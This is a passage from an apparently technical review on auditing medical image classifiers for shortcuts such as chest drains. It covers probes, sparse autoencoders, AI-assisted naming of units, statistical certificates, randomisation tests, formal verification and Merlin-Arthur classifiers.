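Switching off a unit shows only that the model's output depends on that unit. To conclude that the output depends on the drain, the auditor also needs evidence that the unit detects drains. The auditor can check this by erasing the drain from the image and seeing whether the unit's activity and the model's score both fall.

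### Probes

A probe handles step 2 for a whole layer at once. A typical probe predicts σ(*w*·*h* + *c*), where *h* is the list of activities in the layer. Training sets the weights *w* and the constant *c* while the network stays frozen. If a probe trained on drain labels can identify drains in new images, the layer encodes drains. However, the probe may combine the units in a way that the model's later layers never do.

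Pedersen and colleagues used 17 probes on MedCLIP to predict the disease instead of a suspect feature. They plotted each probe's confidence, the distance of its prediction from 0.5, against its depth in the network. The curve is meant to suggest what kind of shortcut the model uses. In earlier experiments with artificial shortcuts, Boland and colleagues found that noise spread over the whole image showed up in the early layers and a red square in the late ones.

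The late rise in confidence on NIH-CXR14, from the thirteenth block, therefore fits a local object such as a drain. For pneumothorax on PadChest, confidence rose by the third block, which fits scanner noise. But images from one of the two scanners also have a letter R in the corner, and only four of that scanner's test images showed pneumothorax. The team concluded that it could not use the curves to tell a diffuse shortcut from a local one.

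The evidence for drains is not much stronger. The edge of a collapsed lung is also small and local, so a model that correctly relied on it could show the same late rise in confidence. Confidence also rose in diseased images without drains. It rose at the thirteenth block when the probes predicted an enlarged heart too, though it stayed lower and the team saw no sign of a shortcut for that prediction. MedCLIP's image network is a ResNet-50, whose last group of blocks begins at about that depth, so part of the rise may come from the network's structure. The confidence measure also doesn't distinguish predictions for a disease from predictions against it, since 0.2 and 0.8 are equally far from 0.5.

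The group comparison adds little because the gap in AUROC was small and the drain labels were unreliable. The probes are new classifiers, so they show what someone could extract from MedCLIP's activity, but not what MedCLIP's own output depends on.

A more informative design would start from verified drain labels. The auditor could calculate the average difference in activity between images with and without a drain, matched for disease, and scale it to length 1 to get a direction *v*. Replacing *h* with *h* − (*h*·*v*)*v* removes the component of *h* along *v*. If the model's own score then changes more than it does when random directions are removed, the model relies on some information along *v*.

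### Naming neurons with an image–text model

Probes can find only concepts for which the auditor has labels. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, start from the neurons instead and look up a name for each one. Their method, SemanticLens, needs an image–text model of the same kind as MONET, which places pictures and phrases in a shared numerical space. For each neuron, SemanticLens does the following:

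1. Collect the images that activate the neuron most. On everyday photographs, 30 were enough.
2. Crop each image to the part that drives the neuron's activity.
3. Place the crops in the image–text model's space and average their positions, which gives the neuron a position *n*.
4. Score each candidate phrase, at position *t*, by cos(*n*, *t*) − cos(*n*, *t*₀).

The cosine is 1 when two positions lie in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The position *t*₀ belongs to an empty phrase, and subtracting its cosine removes the similarity that any text would have. The neuron gets the phrase with the highest score as its name, or no name if every score is too low.

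To audit a model with SemanticLens, the user writes one list of valid concepts and one of suspect concepts. Neurons that match neither list need inspection by hand, since they may respond to something the user didn't anticipate. SemanticLens also estimates how relevant each neuron is to a prediction by tracing the output backwards through the layers. This estimate is an attribution, like a heat map, and does not replace switching the neuron off to test its effect.

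The team audited a VGG-16, an older convolutional network, trained on a public skin-lesion collection to separate melanoma from other lesions. They took the valid concepts from the ABCDE rule, which dermatologists use to assess a lesion's asymmetry, border, colour, diameter and evolution. Some neurons matched recognised signs such as a blue-white veil or irregular streaks, while others matched a ruler, a blue plaster and red skin. According to the relevance estimates, the network used plasters and red skin as strong evidence for "other", and used rulers slightly more as evidence for melanoma than for "other".

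The team then switched off 40 of the 512 neurons in the layer before the output, all with suspect names. Accuracy on images without these artefacts improved a little. To test how the artefacts affected the network, the team pasted rulers and plasters from real photographs onto clean images and tinted others red. The pruned network was almost as sensitive to them as before, and the red tint still cut its accuracy on non-melanoma lesions by more than 20%. Sensitivity fell sharply only when the team retrained the network on images with artefacts pasted in at random.

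The information must therefore have reached the output through neurons the audit had not flagged. The direction of the drop is also puzzling. If red skin counts as evidence for "other", a red tint should have helped the network recognise non-melanoma lesions. An image tinted all over may not resemble one of naturally red skin, or the neuron's name may have been too simple a description of what it responds to.

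In a model that classifies everyday photographs, SemanticLens linked the class "ox" to neurons for palm trees, carts and Indian people. The team then generated pictures with these features but no ox. The model's "ox" score separated real oxen from the generated pictures with an AUROC above 0.98 when only one feature was present, but 0.91 when all three were. With all three, "ox" was also among the model's top five answers for more than half of the pictures. A neuron that looks important may therefore have a modest effect by itself and a larger one in combination with others.

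### Sparse autoencoders

The pruning may have failed partly because single neurons are poor units of analysis. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, and a concept can involve several neurons. The common explanation is superposition, in which a network encodes more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in a layer's activity.

Suppose a layer has two neurons and encodes three features. The edge of a collapsed lung produces the activity (1, 0), a drain (−0.5, 0.87) and a side marker (−0.5, −0.87). Neither neuron stands for the drain, because both respond to the marker as well. A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the three features. It is a small network that rewrites the activity as a few active units out of many. Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues (2025), in *MedSAE*, use the standard form:

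*u* = ReLU(*E*(*h* − *b*) + *c*)

*ĥ* = *Du* + *b*

The matrix *E* converts the activity *h* into the new units *u*, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. The matrix *D* converts the units back into an approximation *ĥ*, and *b* and *c* are constants. Training minimises

‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ Σ *u*<sub>*j*</sub>

where the first term is the reconstruction error and the second charges for every active unit. In the two-neuron example, a sparse autoencoder with one unit per feature could reproduce an image that shows only a drain by setting the drain unit to 1 and the others to 0. It could also set the drain unit to 2 and the others to 1, because the three directions cancel out when added in equal amounts. Both have zero error, but one costs λ and the other 4λ, so training favours the single active unit. Many newer versions drop the penalty and simply keep the most active units.

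Renzulli and colleagues expanded the 512 numbers in MedCLIP's last layer into 8,192 units. The reconstruction captured 98% of the variance, although about 30% of the units never became active.

To switch off one of these units, the auditor sets it to zero, converts the result back with *D*, and runs the rest of the network. Since *ĥ* never matches *h* exactly, the score may change even when no unit is switched off. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a study of aircraft photographs, therefore uses two controls. One converts the activity and converts it back without switching anything off, and the other switches off a random unit. The study also compares switching a unit off at its most active position with switching it off at all 49 positions of the network's 7 × 7 grid.

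In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues at Stanford (2026) tested how much information a few units retain. They trained sparse autoencoders on the activity of two networks processing 909,873 CT and MRI images. The networks were BiomedParse, a biomedical network, and DINOv3, which had learned from general images. With the full activity, simple classifiers reached average AUROCs of 0.907 for BiomedParse and 0.912 for DINOv3 on tasks such as recognising which part of the body an image shows. Ten autoencoder units preserved 87.8% of that performance for BiomedParse and 82.4% for DINOv3.

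These percentages look better than they are because random guessing already gives an AUROC of 0.5. The ten BiomedParse units give an AUROC of about 0.80, which preserves 73% of the full network's advantage over chance. For DINOv3, the figure is about 61%. When BiomedParse had random weights, sparse autoencoders still reconstructed its activity well, explaining up to 91.5% of the variance, but the AUROC never exceeded 0.651. Good reconstruction is therefore not evidence that the units are meaningful.

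The images showed only normal anatomy, without disease, and the team did not switch off units in a diagnostic model. The results show that a few units can encode much of the anatomy in a scan, but not whether a few units could also encode a faint tumour or a shortcut.

### Screening units for shortcuts

In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to look for shortcuts in pneumothorax detection and then intervened on what they found. They built a training set of 1,152 chest X-rays from CheXpert, one per patient. Half showed both pneumothorax and a drain, and half showed neither, so the drain predicted the label perfectly. RAD-DINO, a network already trained on X-rays, turned each image into 768 numbers. They kept it frozen and trained only a linear classifier on its output.

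Their sparse autoencoder had 12,288 units, and 64 could be active at a time. The team kept the 120 units whose peak activity best separated the two halves of the training set. Since the disease and the drain always appeared together, any of these units could have represented either. The team then used a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, to screen the units. For each unit, the model was shown the five training X-rays that activated the unit most, with the active regions highlighted, and scored from 0 to 10 how clearly the unit marked something other than evidence of pneumothorax.

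The team ran the screening with two instructions. In the first, they explained the problem with drains and asked how specifically each unit marked a tube, drain, catheter or line. This yielded 24 units with a score of at least 8. In the second, they didn't mention drains and asked about anything that was not itself evidence of pneumothorax. This yielded 38 units, including 18 of the 24. Even without being told about drains, the language model flagged them, along with ECG leads, text printed on the film and image borders.

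The next step was to make the classifier rely less on the flagged units. The team took 600 X-rays and ranked them by the activity of these units, separately for patients with and without pneumothorax. The average difference in RAD-DINO's activity between the top 40% and the bottom 40% gave a direction *v*. For a linear classifier with the score *w*·*h* + *c*, moving the activity one unit along *v* changes the score by *w*·*v*. In one version of the method, the team therefore retrained the classifier to minimise

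usual loss + λ(*w*·*v*)²

The extra term penalizes the classifier for using that direction without changing the activity itself. The model still encodes the drain but relies on it less. Because drains vary in side, position and angle, the team also tried adding more directions, and eight worked better than one.

The classifier had a worst-group accuracy of 33.3% after ordinary training on the drain-linked images, compared with 56.0% when trained on data balanced for drains. Several versions of the method, which reduces reliance on the flagged features, matched or exceeded 56.0%.

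The test set had only 100 patients, 25 for each combination of pneumothorax and drain, so one patient changes a group's accuracy by four percentage points. A score of 14 out of 25 (56%) has a 95% confidence interval from 37% to 73%, and the gap between 33.3% and 56.0% is about six patients. Averaging the results over three training runs reduces random variation from training but not from the choice of patients. Small advantages over balanced training are therefore weak evidence of a real improvement. Even 56% is only slightly better than tossing a coin, which would on average be right for half of the patients in any group.

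The experiment's perfect link between drain and disease was artificial. In the test set that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined, 20% of the pneumothorax images had no drain, and a model trained on similar data could learn something from such cases. The process also relied on drain labels, although the team that ran the experiment calls it autonomous. The team used the labels to select 600 X-rays, half of them with drains, and to choose the settings by worst-group accuracy on a validation set. An auditor without drain labels could not repeat the experiment in this form.

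The improvement is still evidence of reliance, because it came from an intervention. The classifier must have used something along the penalised directions. It is unclear whether it used the ECG leads or the borders, because the tubes-only list worked about as well as the broader one. Penalising each kind of feature separately would help to answer that.

### Mixed units and wrong names

Sparse autoencoders do not always separate concepts. Renzulli and colleagues had MedGemma, a medical vision-language model, describe what the X-rays that most activated each unit had in common. They then gave MedGemma the description and a balanced set of X-rays, and asked which ones matched. For the autoencoder's units, only 21 distinct descriptions exceeded 70% accuracy, where chance is 50%, and the best reached 82%. For MedCLIP's original neurons, only two descriptions exceeded 70%.

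Many of the 21 descriptions combine several findings. One refers to a severe right-sided pneumothorax with air under the skin and several lines or tubes. If that description is right, switching off the unit would remove the model's signals for both the disease and its best-known shortcut, so a fall in the score would not show which one the model had used.

In *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025) had similar trouble with MAIRA-2, a Microsoft model that writes chest X-ray reports. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 units and had a language model name nearly all of them. They scored each name by how well it predicted whether the unit would be active on new samples, where random guessing scores about 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. Only 288 names (1.8%) scored above 0.75, and 7,500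 (46%) scored below 0.5. One of the best names, at 0.96, concerned the placement or removal of chest tubes.

The team gave the language model that named the features only text, because they doubted it could read X-rays. A feature's name could therefore describe the wording of the accompanying reports, even if the feature responds to something in the image.

The team then altered the activity of units with good names and compared the reports before and after. They used a language model again to judge whether each change concerned the named concept. For the most successful unit, only 11.3% of the reports changed in the intended way and no other. Across all the units, nothing changed in about 35% of cases. One unit had a name about telephoning a doctor immediately with urgent findings, and that name had scored 0.86. Strengthening the unit added a pneumothorax to a report that had ruled one out.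 Radiologists phone doctors about findings like that, so the unit may have represented urgent disease.

These failures do not prove that MAIRA-2 ignores the concepts. For instance, adding an effusion to a report that already mentions one should change nothing. The alteration may also have been too crude, because the team applied the same strength to every word and image position, whether or not the concept was relevant there.

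Wesp and colleagues got better results with an easier test. MedGemma chose a unit's description from five candidates, so chance was 20%. It chose correctly for 70 of 100 BiomedParse units and 83 of 100 DINOv3 units, but the team had selected the 100 units in each network that responded most consistently to particular organs. MedGemma had also written the descriptions, so the same weaknesses could affect both the descriptions and the test. All three teams relied on AI models to judge the names. An auditor should have a clinician look at the images behind any unit that matters to the conclusion, and guaranteeing a name would also require a stated error bound.

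### Concepts spread over many units

Even when a unit is correctly named, other units may carry the same concept. *Sparse Concept Channels in Frozen 3D CT Vision Encoders* (2026) ranked the 1,152 numbers that a CT network produces by how well each one predicted a finding, and tested 18 findings on 1,564 scans. The single best number gave an average AUROC of 0.752. The best ten together gave 0.798, the best fifty 0.804, and all 1,152 gave 0.793. About ten numbers are therefore enough to predict a typical finding as well as the full set does. Some numbers also help predict more than one finding, such as calcification and heart abnormalities.

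As with the X-ray that showed two drains, switching the units off one at a time could lead the auditor to conclude wrongly that the model relies on none of them. The auditor can again switch off random combinations and calculate Shapley values, this time for units instead of image regions. Forty neurons were evidently not enough in the melanoma network.

Choosing units to test by how active they are is also risky. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) examines this problem in language models. To a first approximation, a unit's effect on one input is its activity multiplied by the output's sensitivity to it. Its average effect is therefore the average activity times the average sensitivity, plus the covariance between the two. Suppose a unit has an activity of 1 on one image and 3 on another, and the sensitivities are 0.3 and −0.1. The average activity is 2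 and the average sensitivity is 0.1, which suggests an effect of 0.2. The actual effects are 0.3 and −0.3, which average to zero. In the study, the covariance was larger than the product of the averages for a substantial share of the units. The example also shows why an auditor should report the effect on each image as well as the average, since the unit changes both images' scores.

A unit's direction can match a concept perfectly even if the unit has no effect. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on data with known features. A unit's direction in the decoder *D* can match that of a true feature even though the encoder *E* never activates the unit when the feature is present. The paper proposes measuring ablation specificity, which is the change in the target feature when the unit is switched off, divided by the average change in all the other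 features. If switching off a "drain" unit lowers the drain signal by 0.8 and changes the other signals by 0.1 on average, the specificity is 8. A value near 1 means that the unit affects its supposed concept no more than it affects the others. Calculating specificity requires a separate signal for each concept, which real medical images rarely provide, but probes trained on well-labelled features could serve as a substitute.

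### Unstable concept explanations

Some systems present their reasoning as a short list of concepts, such as "lesion" or "optic disc", with a score for each. The list is easier to read than a heat map, but it can change for reasons unrelated to the patient. *ConceptSMILE* (Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues, 2026) tests for this from outside the system and needs only the concept scores. It adapts LIME to estimate which image regions each score depends on.

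The team tried it on 40 retinal photographs from four public datasets. MedSAM, which outlines structures in medical images, and a general vision-language model supplied scores for lesions, blood vessels and the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. The team then added a date or a hospital logo to the photographs and compared the important regions before and after. They measured overlap by dividing the number of regions that were important both times by the number that were important at least once, so 1 means no change.

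| Dataset and concept | MedSAM, date | MedSAM, logo | Vision-language model, date | Vision-language model, logo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDRiD, lesion | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| IDRiD, optic disc | 0.98 | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.43 |
| APTOS, lesion | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| APTOS, optic disc | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.43 | 0.67 |

Adding a date to the IDRiD photographs barely changed MedSAM's explanation for the optic disc, but adding a logo changed it a great deal. In the APTOS photographs, the logo made almost no difference. Neither system was more stable overall, so an auditor has to test each concept separately and with more than one artefact.

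The numbers are coarse because the team divided each photograph into only about seven regions. If an explanation highlights five regions before and five after, and three of them are the same, the overlap is 3/7, or 0.43. The team also used only ten photographs from each dataset, and the method hides regions by painting them black, which can introduce missingness bias.

A stable explanation can also be unfaithful, since one that hardly responds to the image will hardly respond to an added logo either. To measure faithfulness, the team correlated the amount of relevant evidence hidden with the change in the concept's score. For the vision-language model, the correlation was between 0.58 and 0.71 for blood vessels, depending on the dataset, but only between 0.18 and 0.45 for lesions. Its lesion explanations were among the least faithful, even though they were among the most stable when a date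 stamp was added.

Mollapour and colleagues acknowledge that none of these measures proves that a concept causes a model's output. Their study audits the concept scores but includes no diagnosis that could depend on them. They also planned to test Gemini, but the large number of altered retinal images appeared to trigger the provider's safety or usage restrictions. Auditors who can access a commercial model only through its public interface may need to get permission first.

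## Turning a finding into a certificate

If an auditor erases the chest drain from 300 X-rays and the model's decision never changes, the auditor has learned something about those 300 X-rays. A hospital that is choosing a model needs to know about the patients it will scan next. A certificate is a statement about a model's reliance that extends to such untested cases, with a stated error bound and under stated assumptions. For example:

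> For version 3.2 of the model, erasing a visible chest drain reverses the decision for fewer than 1% of adult emergency patients who have one (95% confidence). The auditor drew 300 such patients at random from the hospital's 2026 records, and assumes that each edit removed the drain and changed nothing else.

This example has everything a certificate needs: the claim, the population the auditor sampled, the error bound (1%), the confidence level and the assumptions. The confidence level means that if the true rate were 1% or more, an auditor who followed this procedure would issue the certificate at most 5% of the time.

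A certificate can concern one image, a population of images or a part of the model. A certificate for one image might establish that a certain region raised this patient's score, but the same may not be true for the next patient. A certificate for a population puts an upper limit on how often something happens, without identifying the patients it happens to. A certificate for a part of the model might establish that a neuron responds to chest drains, but the model's output may not depend on that neuron.

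### Counting reversed decisions

If erasing the drain reverses the decision for a share *p* of patients, the chance of seeing no reversal among *n* random patients is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For 300 patients, this chance is 5% when *p* is 0.99%, rounded to 1% in the example. If *p* were higher, the auditor would have seen at least one reversal more than 95% of the time.

Dividing 3 by the number of patients gives nearly the same answer. Drug-safety specialists use this shortcut, called the rule of three, when nobody in a trial has a particular side effect. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that such a trial does not show that the drug never causes the side effect.

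Testing many features on the same patients weakens the bound. If each of 20 certificates had a 5% chance of being false, and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false certificate would be 64%. To keep the overall risk at 5%, the auditor can allow each certificate a 0.25% risk of being false. Solving (1 − *p*)<sup>300</sup> = 0.0025 gives a bound of about 2%, and returning to a 1% bound would take 597 patients. The rule of three works only at 95% confidence, so *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends a formula with an adjustable error level.

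When some decisions reverse, the auditor can use the Clopper–Pearson method to find the reversal rate at which as few reversals as observed, or fewer, would occur only 5% of the time, or 0.25% of the time when auditing 20 features.

| Reversals among 300 patients | Upper bound, one feature | Upper bound, 20 features |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 1 | 1.6% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 3.9% |
| 8 | 4.8% | 6.4% |

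A count of reversals can miss reliance, because erasing the drain might lower every score without pushing any below the decision threshold. The auditor can avoid this by counting score changes above a chosen size. Supporting the claim proposed earlier, that erasing a drain lowers the score by more than 0.05 in at most 5% of the patients who have one, would require 59 patients with no exceptions, or 300 patients with at most eight.

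Several mistakes can invalidate this calculation. One is counting patients who don't have the feature. If the auditor draws 300 patients from the whole emergency department and only 15 have a drain, finding no reversals limits the rate among patients with drains to 18%, not 1%.

Another mistake is to count several images of one patient as separate evidence. Shafie, Hamilton and colleagues (2026), in *TRUST*, trained a model to dismiss mammograms that clearly show no cancer, so that radiologists need not review them. They used the Clopper–Pearson method, at 99% confidence, to limit the cancer rate among the dismissed cases. One of their datasets contains 26,988 images from only 5,997 screening cases. Images from the same case share a patient and a scanner, so the team counted each case once and gave it the highest score among its images. Suppose an auditor has four images from each of 75 patients,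 and a patient's four images always give the same result. The auditor has 75 observations rather than 300, and the bound is 3.9%.

The edits also have to remove the whole drain. If the editing tool leaves a visible piece in a tenth of the images, and the model's decision can reverse only in the others, the bound rises from 1% to about 1.1%. The error could be much larger if the tool fails mainly on the drains that affect the model most. An auditor can look for such failures by running the same edits on a control classifier known to rely on drains.

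Finally, the auditor has to set the tolerance before seeing any results. *DDxBasis* (2026), a study of medical image classifiers built on pretrained networks, set a limit of 0.05 in this way. To test a variable such as view position (the direction in which the beam passes through the patient), it compared two AUROCs. The first used diseased images from the group where the disease is common and healthy images from the group where it is rare, and the second used the reverse. A model that uses the group to predict the disease scores higher on the first.

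For view position on chest X-rays, the gap was 0.225, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.210 to 0.242, so the classifier clearly failed. For film rotation, the gap was 0.046, just inside the limit. Rotating a film leaves black corners, and when the team filled them in, the gap was 0.051, just outside the limit. The team concluded that the classifier was not relying on the corners. Someone who chose the limit after seeing these numbers could have made either rotation result pass or fail. A certificate would also require the upper end of the confidence interval, not just the estimate, to be below the limit.

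### Testing one region of one image

Counting puts a bound on how often a feature affects the decision. To show that a region affected a particular patient's score, an auditor can use the SHAP-XRT randomisation test (Teneggi, Bharti and colleagues, 2022). It is derived from a statistical test of whether two quantities are related once others are known.

Let *j* be the region under test and *C* a set of other regions that stay visible. The test fills in everything else with random content that would be realistic given what is visible. Its null hypothesis, the assumption that it tries to disprove, is that

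*f*(*X*<sub>*C*∪{*j*}</sub>) and *f*(*X*<sub>*C*</sub>) have the same distribution

where *X*<sub>*C*∪{*j*}</sub> is the image with *C* and *j* kept and the rest filled in, and *X*<sub>*C*</sub> is the image with only *C* kept. In other words, once the model has seen *C*, seeing the real content of *j* makes no difference to the scores it gives. The test has four steps:

1. Keep *C* and *j*, fill in the rest at random, and record the model's score, *t*.
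2. Keep only *C*, fill in the rest (including *j*) at random, and record the score.
3. Repeat step 2 until there are *K* such scores.
4. Calculate *p* = (1 + the number of these scores that are at least *t*) / (*K* + 1).

Suppose that *j* contains a chest drain and *C* is the rest of the X-ray. Step 1 then has nothing to fill in, so *t* is the score for the original image, say 0.70. If two of 99 redrawn images score 0.70 or more, *p* is 3/100, or 0.03. When the null hypothesis is true, *p* is 0.05 or less at most 5% of the time, for any kind of model. The auditor can therefore conclude, with a known risk of a false alarm, that the drain raised this patient's score. To test whether a region lowered the score, the auditor replaces *f* with 1 − *f*.

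With *K* redrawn images, the smallest possible *p* is 1/(*K* + 1), so a test at the 5% level needs at least 19 redrawn images. If the auditor tests 20 regions, each at the 0.25% level, each test needs at least 399.

The result depends on what else is visible. Teneggi and colleagues trained a network to detect trophozoites, an infectious type of cell, in images of blood smears. They divided each image into quadrants, which gives eight possible choices of *C* for each quadrant. In an image with one infected cell, all eight tests for its quadrant gave a *p* near zero. In an image with infected cells in two quadrants, the tests for one of these quadrants rejected the null hypothesis only in the half where the other infected quadrant was hidden. This is the same situation as in the earlier X-ray with two drains.

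Shapley values average over the same choices of *C*, and Teneggi and colleagues proved that a Shapley value φ limits the expected *p* of a combined test over all of them. When *K* is large, the limit is 2(1 − φ). To expect a rejection at the 5% level from this formula alone, the auditor would need a Shapley value of at least 0.975, so a large Shapley value is a poor substitute for running the test. The drain in the earlier three-region example had a Shapley value of 0.45, which gives an uninformative limit of 1.1, since *p* cannot exceed 1. Even in the blood smear with two infected quadrants, the Shapley values of about 0.5 were too small to reject a hypothesis that was plainly false.

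The guarantee assumes that the random content comes from the true distribution of such images. A generative model only approximates that distribution, and in the blood-smear experiment the team filled the hidden quadrants with an average of the training images instead. Realistic filling can also hide the model's reliance on a region. If part of a drain remains visible outside the region, a good generator will draw the missing piece back in, and the redrawn images will score as high as the original. A large *p* is therefore not evidence that the model ignores the region, and the auditor needs counting to show that.

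### Explanations that hold when more of the image is visible

Some methods explain a model's decision by presenting a small set of image patches as enough to produce it. Such an explanation can mislead if revealing a little more of the image changes the decision. *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing* (Xue, Alur and Wong, 2023) shows this for a network that detects pneumonia on chest X-rays. When the network was given only the quarter of the image that SHAP ranked highest, adding a single patch, 1/64 of the image, changed its confidence considerably.

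They call an explanation stable if adding any of the hidden patches leaves the decision unchanged. With 16 of 64 patches visible, there are 2<sup>48</sup>, or about 280 trillion, sets of patches to add, which is too many to check. Their solution, multiplicative smoothing, makes many copies of the image, keeps each patch in each copy with probability λ, and replaces the model's original output with the average of its outputs on the copies.

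Adding a patch to the explanation affects only the copies that keep it, which are a share λ of the total. The patch can therefore lower the average score of the leading class by at most λ and raise that of the runner-up by at most λ. If the two scores are *g*<sub>A</sub> and *g*<sub>B</sub>, the decision is certain to survive the addition of fewer than

*r* = (*g*<sub>A</sub> − *g*<sub>B</sub>) / (2λ)

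patches. If the smoothed model gives pneumonia 0.9 and no pneumonia 0.1, and λ is 1/4, *r* is 1.6, so any one patch is safe. If λ is 1/8 and the scores stay the same, *r* is 3.2, and any three are safe. The scores usually don't stay the same, because the model now sees only an eighth of the patches in each copy. In tests on everyday photographs, accuracy fell as λ did, especially for a convolutional network.

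The same formula, applied to the scores for the full image, limits the effect of hiding patches outside the explanation. This comes closer to a certificate about reliance. If the drain lies outside the explanation and covers fewer than *r* patches, hiding it cannot change the decision. But *r* cannot exceed 1/(2λ), which is 4 when λ is 1/8, and a long drain could easily cross more than four of the 64 patches.

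A more basic limitation for an audit is that the guarantee applies to the smoothed model, so it would cover a commercial product only if the developer sold the smoothed version. *EnsembleSHAP* (Wang and Jia, 2026) proves a related guarantee, but it also requires a special design, a classifier that votes over random subsets of the input.

Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, removed the need for smoothing. Their method adds random sets of up to *r* hidden patches to the explanation and counts how often the decision changes. If it never changes in

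*N* ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − ε)

trials, then with confidence 1 − δ a random addition changes it with probability at most ε. For 95% confidence and an ε of 1%, *N* is 299. This is the calculation for the 300 patients again, except that each trial is a new mask on one patient's image, so the result covers only that patient. In experiments on photographs cut into 196 patches, these certificates were still informative for additions of around 100 patches, while those from smoothing gave no guarantee beyond 1/(2λ).

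The certificates from sampling are weaker in one respect, because they cover most additions instead of all of them. In those experiments, the explanation contained 49 patches and the other 147 were hidden. When *r* is 10, about 93% of the random additions contain exactly ten patches, because there are far more ways to add ten than fewer. If one particular patch changes the decision whenever it appears, 299 trials would almost certainly reveal it, since it is in about 7% of the additions. If the change requires two particular patches together, such as both ends of a drain, it happens in only about 0.4% of the additions, so the certificate could be correct and still miss the shortcut. An auditor who suspects the drain should add exactly those patches. Both stability methods also set hidden patches to zero, so missingness bias can affect them.

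### Formal proofs for single images

For a small enough network, an auditor can prove a claim about one image without sampling. A program called a verifier takes the network's weights and a range for each pixel, and calculates limits on the output over all images within those ranges. If the lowest possible score for the current class is above the highest possible score for the others, the decision cannot change within those ranges. If the limits are too loose to settle this, the verifier splits the problem into smaller cases and calculates limits for each.

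De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, use a verifier to sort the pixels of an image. They allow each pixel to change by at most ε and take the pixels one at a time. For each one, they ask whether the decision survives every allowed change to this pixel and to all those already cleared. There are three possible answers:

- The verifier proves that the decision survives. The pixel is invariant, and it may vary in all later questions.
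- The verifier finds a change that reverses the decision. The pixel is a counterfactual, and it stays fixed from then on.
- The verifier runs out of time. The pixel is unknown.

Older methods put unknown pixels in the explanation along with the counterfactuals, which can make the explanation too large to be useful. The new method reports them separately and lets them vary in later questions. De Palma and colleagues illustrate the difference with a tiny network that classifies breast tumours from nine numbers. Both methods prove the first five numbers invariant, find a counterfactual for the sixth and run out of time on the seventh. The older method keeps the seventh fixed, proves the eighth invariant and runs out of time on the ninth. The new one lets the seventh vary and finds counterfactuals for both the eighth and the ninth.

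In the example, the eighth number is invariant if the seventh stays fixed and counterfactual if the seventh may vary, so the labels describe combinations of inputs. They also depend on the order in which the method goes through the inputs.

The difficulty is computing time, which in the worst case grows exponentially with the size of the network. Earlier work could handle networks with only tens of ReLU units. The new algorithm finds counterfactuals in networks with hundreds of thousands, but one of its main test cases is still recognizing handwritten digits in images of 28 × 28 pixels. The mammography network that Shafie and colleagues used takes images of 1,520 × 912 pixels, about 1,800 times as many. The larger networks that De Palma and colleagues tested had also been trained in a way that makes them easier to verify.

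Even with unlimited computing power, this kind of proof would establish less than an auditor usually wants to know. In the digit example, ε was a quarter of the full brightness range. Erasing a drain can change pixels by more than that, so proving that the pixels along the drain are invariant would not show that the model's decision stays the same when the drain is removed.

A verifier also needs the model's weights. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) argues that causal explanations have the same formal properties as the logic-based explanations a verifier produces, and that an auditor can compute them from the model's outputs alone. For real image classifiers, its algorithms only approximate these explanations, so the auditor loses the certainty of a proof.

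### Merlin-Arthur classifiers

Another approach is to build a classifier that can decide only on the basis of evidence it has displayed. Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*, took the idea from interactive proofs, a branch of computer science in which a verifier checks evidence from a source it cannot trust. The classifier consists of three programs, usually neural networks:

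- Arthur receives a small fragment of an image and answers with one of two classes or "don't know".
- Merlin receives the whole image and selects a fragment that should lead Arthur to the correct class.
- Morgana also receives the whole image, but selects a fragment that should lead Arthur to the wrong class.

Arthur gets no information about whether Merlin or Morgana selected a fragment. Training alternates between them, so Arthur gets better at using Merlin's fragments and resisting Morgana's.

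Morgana is necessary because Merlin and Arthur could otherwise develop a code. If the task is to detect pneumothorax, Merlin could select a piece of the left shoulder whenever the patient has the disease and a piece of the right shoulder otherwise. Arthur would then classify every image correctly from fragments that contain no evidence of the disease. Morgana breaks this code because every X-ray shows both shoulders, so she can select the left one from a healthy patient. Arthur's best response is to answer "don't know" when shown a shoulder, and Merlin then has to select something that healthy patients lack.

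An auditor can measure two error rates on a test set. Completeness is the share of images that Arthur classifies correctly from Merlin's fragments, and ε<sub>c</sub> is the share it gets wrong or leaves undecided. Soundness is the share for which Morgana fails to make Arthur output the wrong class, and ε<sub>s</sub> is the share for which it succeeds. Each error rate is taken from the class where it is higher.

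What the auditor really wants to know is the precision of Merlin's fragments. Take an image, let Merlin select a fragment, and then pick another image at random from all those that contain the same fragment. Precision is the probability that the two images belong to the same class. If it is close to 1, the fragment nearly determines the class. Measuring precision directly is usually impossible, because a fragment of an X-ray rarely recurs exactly in another X-ray. Wäldchen and colleagues proved that the average precision is at least

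1 − ε<sub>c</sub> − *k*ε<sub>s</sub> / (1 − ε<sub>c</sub> + *k*ε<sub>s</sub>/*B*), where *k* = κ/α

*B* is the size of the larger class divided by that of the smaller. The relative success rate α compares how often Morgana and Merlin succeed on images that contain fragments Merlin uses. If Morgana is a weak network, α is small, and a low ε<sub>s</sub> proves little. The asymmetric feature correlation κ describes the dataset and is the hardest part of the formula to understand.

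Suppose that the classes are equally common, that ε<sub>c</sub> is 5% and that ε<sub>s</sub> is 2%. The guaranteed precision then depends on *k*:

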